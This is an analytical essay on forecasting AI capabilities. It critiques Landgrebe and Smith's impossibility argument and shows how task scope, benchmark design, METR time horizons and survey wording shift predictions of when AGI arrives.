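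The step from "non-ergodic" to "impossible to model" needs much more support. Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag and tosses it forever. The bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. The average over both possible draws is 50%, but no single history will have that average, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet it is very easy to predict after a dozen tosses. The gamble is also easy to model, because its two multipliers never change, and a learner that worked them out could tell the player to stop.

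Landgrebe and Smith say that the simple gamble doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack the recurrent patterns a model would need. This empirical claim can't be entirely true, because they accept that language models capture most of syntax, which is part of human behaviour. The dispute is over how much of the rest has patterns that a machine could learn, and calling the system non-ergodic doesn't settle it.

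Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they criticise two quick arguments for the possibility of general AI. One relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They point out that this shows a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. The other relies on the principle that a computer can simulate any physical system, and therefore a brain. They reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require knowing the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ particles. So neither argument proves that anyone can build general AI, though it may still be possible.

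People live in the same non-ergodic world, so the argument should apply to them too. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But human learning also draws on the past. A driver can cope in an unfamiliar city even though nothing guarantees that experience from other cities will help, so competence doesn't require such a guarantee. If the driver copes because the new streets are enough like the old ones, a machine might be able to do the same.

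They try to avoid this by saying that a computer needs a mathematical model and the brain doesn't. They don't claim that the mind is more than physical, so the difference has to lie in what engineers can build. But a machine can be competent without containing a complete model of the brain or its environment. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a model of his brain, and evolution produced brains without any model. Engineers who train a neural network don't have to write down the patterns it will use. The fourth premise is therefore true only if "mathematical model" includes any program that training might produce, and there is no proof of the third premise when the term is used that broadly.

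Landgrebe and Smith argue that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system and would still have trouble forecasting an open environment. A living person is also a single trajectory with the same trouble, yet they count people as intelligent. An exact simulation of a competent person would presumably be as competent as the original.

Landgrebe and Smith also deny that high benchmark scores are good evidence of general ability. Their examples include SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. When a harder successor with less public material came out, leading models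 scored about 23% on it, compared with above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that some of the gap comes from the successor's greater difficulty, and that bad tests can't prove machines incapable.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that constantly renewed tests will show that machines can't cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost every long prompt is a new sequence and models answer many of them well. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 are a more demanding test, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on them when it could keep its reasoning between moves. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly object that these games, which are short and have fixed rules, are far less open-ended than a job. Epoch AI's office tasks are more like a job, and no model met the standard for employees on them. That is a real weakness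 of models in 2026, but it would be evidence of a permanent limit only if later models failed to reduce it.

A better test would change the rules partway through a long task, without warning, and measure how quickly people and machines recover. Testers would need to invent new changes each time so that developers couldn't train for them. If people kept recovering while successive generations of models didn't, Landgrebe and Smith would have evidence for the difference between brains and machines that their argument assumes.

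## What task-relative intelligence means for forecasts

A forecast of when AI will reach some level depends on which tasks make up that level. Two people who agree about how fast AI is improving can give dates decades apart if one is thinking of software work and the other of all office work.

### One panel, two milestones

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with very good forecasting records) and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked them when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as a system that is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.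 The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median date of 2050. The median superforecaster's date was 2047.

The same panel also forecast when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert expected this by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. Moving from software to all non-physical work therefore adds about twenty years to the forecast, although the broader milestone also requires a higher standard of performance.

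The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Someone who gave both median answers, an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if so, a 50% chance by 2050, would put the overall chance by 2050 at 80% × 50%, or 40%. The experts' 75% date was 2065, so the same calculation gives a 60% chance by then. The overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065.

The word "every" probably accounts for much of the delay. Suppose AI has a 95% chance of mastering each of 50 occupations by some year. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that AI masters all 50 is only 8% (0.95 to the power of 50). If they all depend on one ability, so that AI masters either all of the occupations or none, the chance is 95%. A forecaster's date for "every occupation" therefore depends partly on whether different skills share a common cause, which correlations between benchmark scores can't show.

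AI can reach narrow milestones while broad ones remain far off. The median expert surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*). This was a major achievement in mathematics, but it is weak evidence about when AI will be able to manage a hospital ward.

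### Every task and every occupation

An older survey shows that the wording of a question can change the forecast date even when its scope hardly changes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date for machines that could fully automate every occupation was 2116.

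An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. The forecast date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but it was 69 years later. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something short and well defined, while "occupation" makes them think of a surgeon or a head teacher. The forecasts were also unstable. The date for tasks was 13 years sooner than in a survey a year earlier, and the date for occupations was 48 years sooner.

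Public disagreements between AI leaders have the same problem. At Davos in January 2026, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five. Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, but he means a system with all human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. Amodei is surely more optimistic than Hassabis, but we can't tell by how much from their dates, because they are predicting different things. FutureSearch, which charts how forecasters' AGI dates have changed, uses one definition for everybody and admits that it fits some of them only loosely.

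### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the figures that many forecasters rely on. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

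probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks, β averages about 0.6. A model with a horizon of two hours should then succeed at 50% of two-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 14% of sixteen-hour tasks. If it has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, its horizon drops from two hours to about 24 minutes.

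The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work by itself. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day. An experienced employee might need much less time for the same work.

The estimates are also imprecise. In January 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%,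 but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Even within software, each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

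### How the horizon differs between domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, using existing benchmarks and sometimes only rough estimates of human times:

| Domain | Horizon in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, mathematics contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
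| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | a different measure, based on time between failures | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | none |

If time horizons in two domains have the same doubling time, the domain with the shorter horizon lags the other by a fixed amount of time. A horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind. At four months per doubling, that is a delay of about two years, and METR estimates a similar delay for computer use. At 20 months per doubling, the delay would be more than nine years. Differences in growth rate matter more over longer periods. In five years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold.

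The method fails for some work. Models did almost as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones, so a video's length barely predicts difficulty. On one set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price didn't predict whether a model could do it either. Before applying the software trend to another occupation, a forecaster therefore needs to know whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI there, as well as the current level and growth rate. METR had none of this information for management or nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States.

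### The latest figures from real work

More recent evidence suggests that agents' success varies widely by task even inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. For tasks of two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. But agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These tasks may differ in length as well as kind, but a buyer who treated "AI research" as a single skill would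 badly misjudge how well agents do some of them.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam estimates that agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Converting Epoch's index into a METR horizon gives estimates 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

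A rough check supports the OpenAI figure. A METR-style curve through the two October success rates, using the midpoint of each range of task lengths, has an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The same curve has a 50% horizon of more than two hours, so OpenAI's data can be described as showing that agents can do 16-minute research tasks or two-hour ones, depending on the success rate required. Part of the gap that Naam found also comes from the human times. Specialists can be up to ten times faster than the people METR hires, which would leave a gap of three or four times. That is still enough to delay a forecast, though by less than Naam's headline comparison suggests. Naam also reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, and a lower growth rate would matter more than any fixed gap.

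One likely cause is that developers train models heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work where correctness is harder to verify. METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added tasks that are harder to verify. In one, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored and found not useful in any case. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

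The software trend is a reasonable guide to other work only if people can check that work easily and developers have a reason to train for it. For other kinds of work, a forecaster should measure performance directly, even if only on a few dozen tasks, or give a range wide enough to include much slower growth.

### ARC-AGI-3 as a test of forecasting

ARC-AGI-3 is a rare case where forecasts can be compared with what happened. In spring 2026, when leading models scored below 1%, Chollet said that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. Semafor suggested that the test could therefore serve as an early warning.

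In July GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%, up from 0.43% for GPT-5.5, released three months earlier. Alberto pointed out that if the line on the chart continued, models would saturate the test by the end of the year. A percentage can't keep multiplying, so it is better to extrapolate the odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The odds rose by a factor of about 20, from 1 to 232 to 1 to 12. Two more rises of the same size would give scores of 62% in October and 97% in January.

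GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, a month early, and by December the best score in the standard set-up was 81.2%. When models could keep their reasoning between moves, the score reached 100% in November. The extrapolation was very good for one based on two results, but whether models had saturated the test by the end of the year depends on the harness, which the forecast didn't specify. Alberto also thought that better software around the model, rather than greater intelligence, would take scores to 50%. This was wrong, at least for the standard set-up, where a better model passed 50% with the same software.

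By the criterion Chollet gave in the spring, AI made real progress towards AGI in 2026. In a comment published by OpenAI, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt called Astra a "meaningful step change" in how efficiently models learn new environments. But ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A few dozen games cover a tiny part of that range, and we can't predict from a high score on them when AI will match humans on the rest.

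Before any of this, in 2025, Chollet told Dwarkesh Patel that he had shortened his estimate for AGI from about ten years to about five, which would mean around 2030. In March 2026 he argued on the podcast *Lightcone* (2026) that current systems may be reaching their limits and that true general intelligence may require a fundamentally different approach. The rise in scores since then counts against the idea that those systems were near their limits, at least on games like these. It's less clear whether the rise should bring the date forward, because anyone who already expected AGI around 2030 must have expected scores to rise steeply at some point.

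Low scores have misled people too. The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* gives leading models' weakness on the first two ARC tests as one reason for its prediction. Models have since scored over 90% on both. The prediction may still come true, but the early low scores no longer support it.

### Tracking skill and tracking learning

A forecaster can track how well AI systems do specific tasks or how efficiently they learn new ones. Skill at specific tasks is the better guide to when AI will process insurance claims or be able to break into a power company's network, because how the system acquired the skill doesn't matter in either case.

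Forecasts of skill have been wrong in both directions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes much faster progress than expected. An earlier study had measured the length of tasks that models could do without first writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it forecast a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra's horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, so it may have reached the level forecast for the end of the decade in less than a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was also too cautious. The median expert thought the longest 80% horizon on METR's tasks would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but one model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

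Amodei's forecast about software developers looks wrong in the other direction. In mid-November, about nine weeks before its deadline, OpenAI was reporting that agents could do only a quarter of its tasks in one kind of coding. People who forecast from benchmarks tend to predict progress on the benchmark too late and progress on the job too early, because AI developers can train for the benchmark directly, while the job also includes parts that nobody knows how to score.

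Tracking one skill can still be enough if that skill affects all the others. The AI Futures Project forecasts an "Automated Coder", which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's original model used METR's coding horizon to predict when this would happen. If AI automated the rest of AI research, progress in every other occupation might speed up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of superintelligence that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, but not by much. But research also involves choosing what to work on, and METR's results on designing tests suggest that models are much weaker at this than at coding.

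Learning efficiency is a more useful measure for tasks that nobody can list in advance, such as responding to a new disease or a change in the law. A company that expects its work to change every few months might reasonably choose a model that is slightly worse today but learns faster. The same measure would help a government estimate how much time it will have between the discovery of a dangerous technique and the point when a model can use it.

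This approach has also failed. GPT-5.6's low score on ARC-AGI-3 in July did not predict its strength in mathematics. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% would, on its own, have suggested that it would pick up office work quickly, but Hong found that no model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Efficient learning in small games may not carry over to work with vague instructions and slow feedback. A developer that can afford enough training data may also automate a job with a system that doesn't learn efficiently. For jobs with plentiful data, forecasts based on tests of quick learning could therefore put automation much too late.

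### Rewriting a vague forecast

Take the forecast "AI will match human professionals by 2030." To make it possible to check, the forecaster has to fill in at least these details:

| Detail | Choice |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 400 real assignments from 2030, 100 each from software, accounting, contract law and graphic design, which the testers pick at random and keep private |
| Weighting | each occupation counts for a quarter of the score |
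| Resources | one attempt per assignment, at no more than the human fee |
| Harness | the developer's ordinary agent software, with settings that any customer can use |
| Human baseline | the median of five professionals with at least five years' experience, who get the same files and one working day |
| Success | judges who don't know who did the work rate it at least as good as the baseline |

The forecast then becomes "There is a 40% chance that on 31 December 2030, a system on general sale will succeed on at least 90% of these assignments, under these conditions." The 40% is only an example, but the forecaster has to give some probability, because "will" alone doesn't show how sure the forecaster is.

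Each choice can change the answer. People who already know the project would be harder to beat than people who see the files for the first time, as METR's human times show. A harness that loses the model's reasoning between steps could lower the model's score by many points, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. The fee limit rules out a system that succeeds only by making a thousand attempts and paying someone to choose the best.

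The weighting of occupations alone can move the date by years. Suppose that at the end of 2030, the best system succeeds on 95% of the software assignments, 92% in accounting, 90% in law and 70% in design. With equal weights it averages 86.75%, which is below 90%, so the forecast is false. If software counts for 55% and the others for 15% each, the average is 90.05% and the forecast is true. If only design then improves, by five points a year, the equally weighted average reaches 90% in the second half of 2033, but the system doesn't reach 90% in every occupation until the end of 2034.
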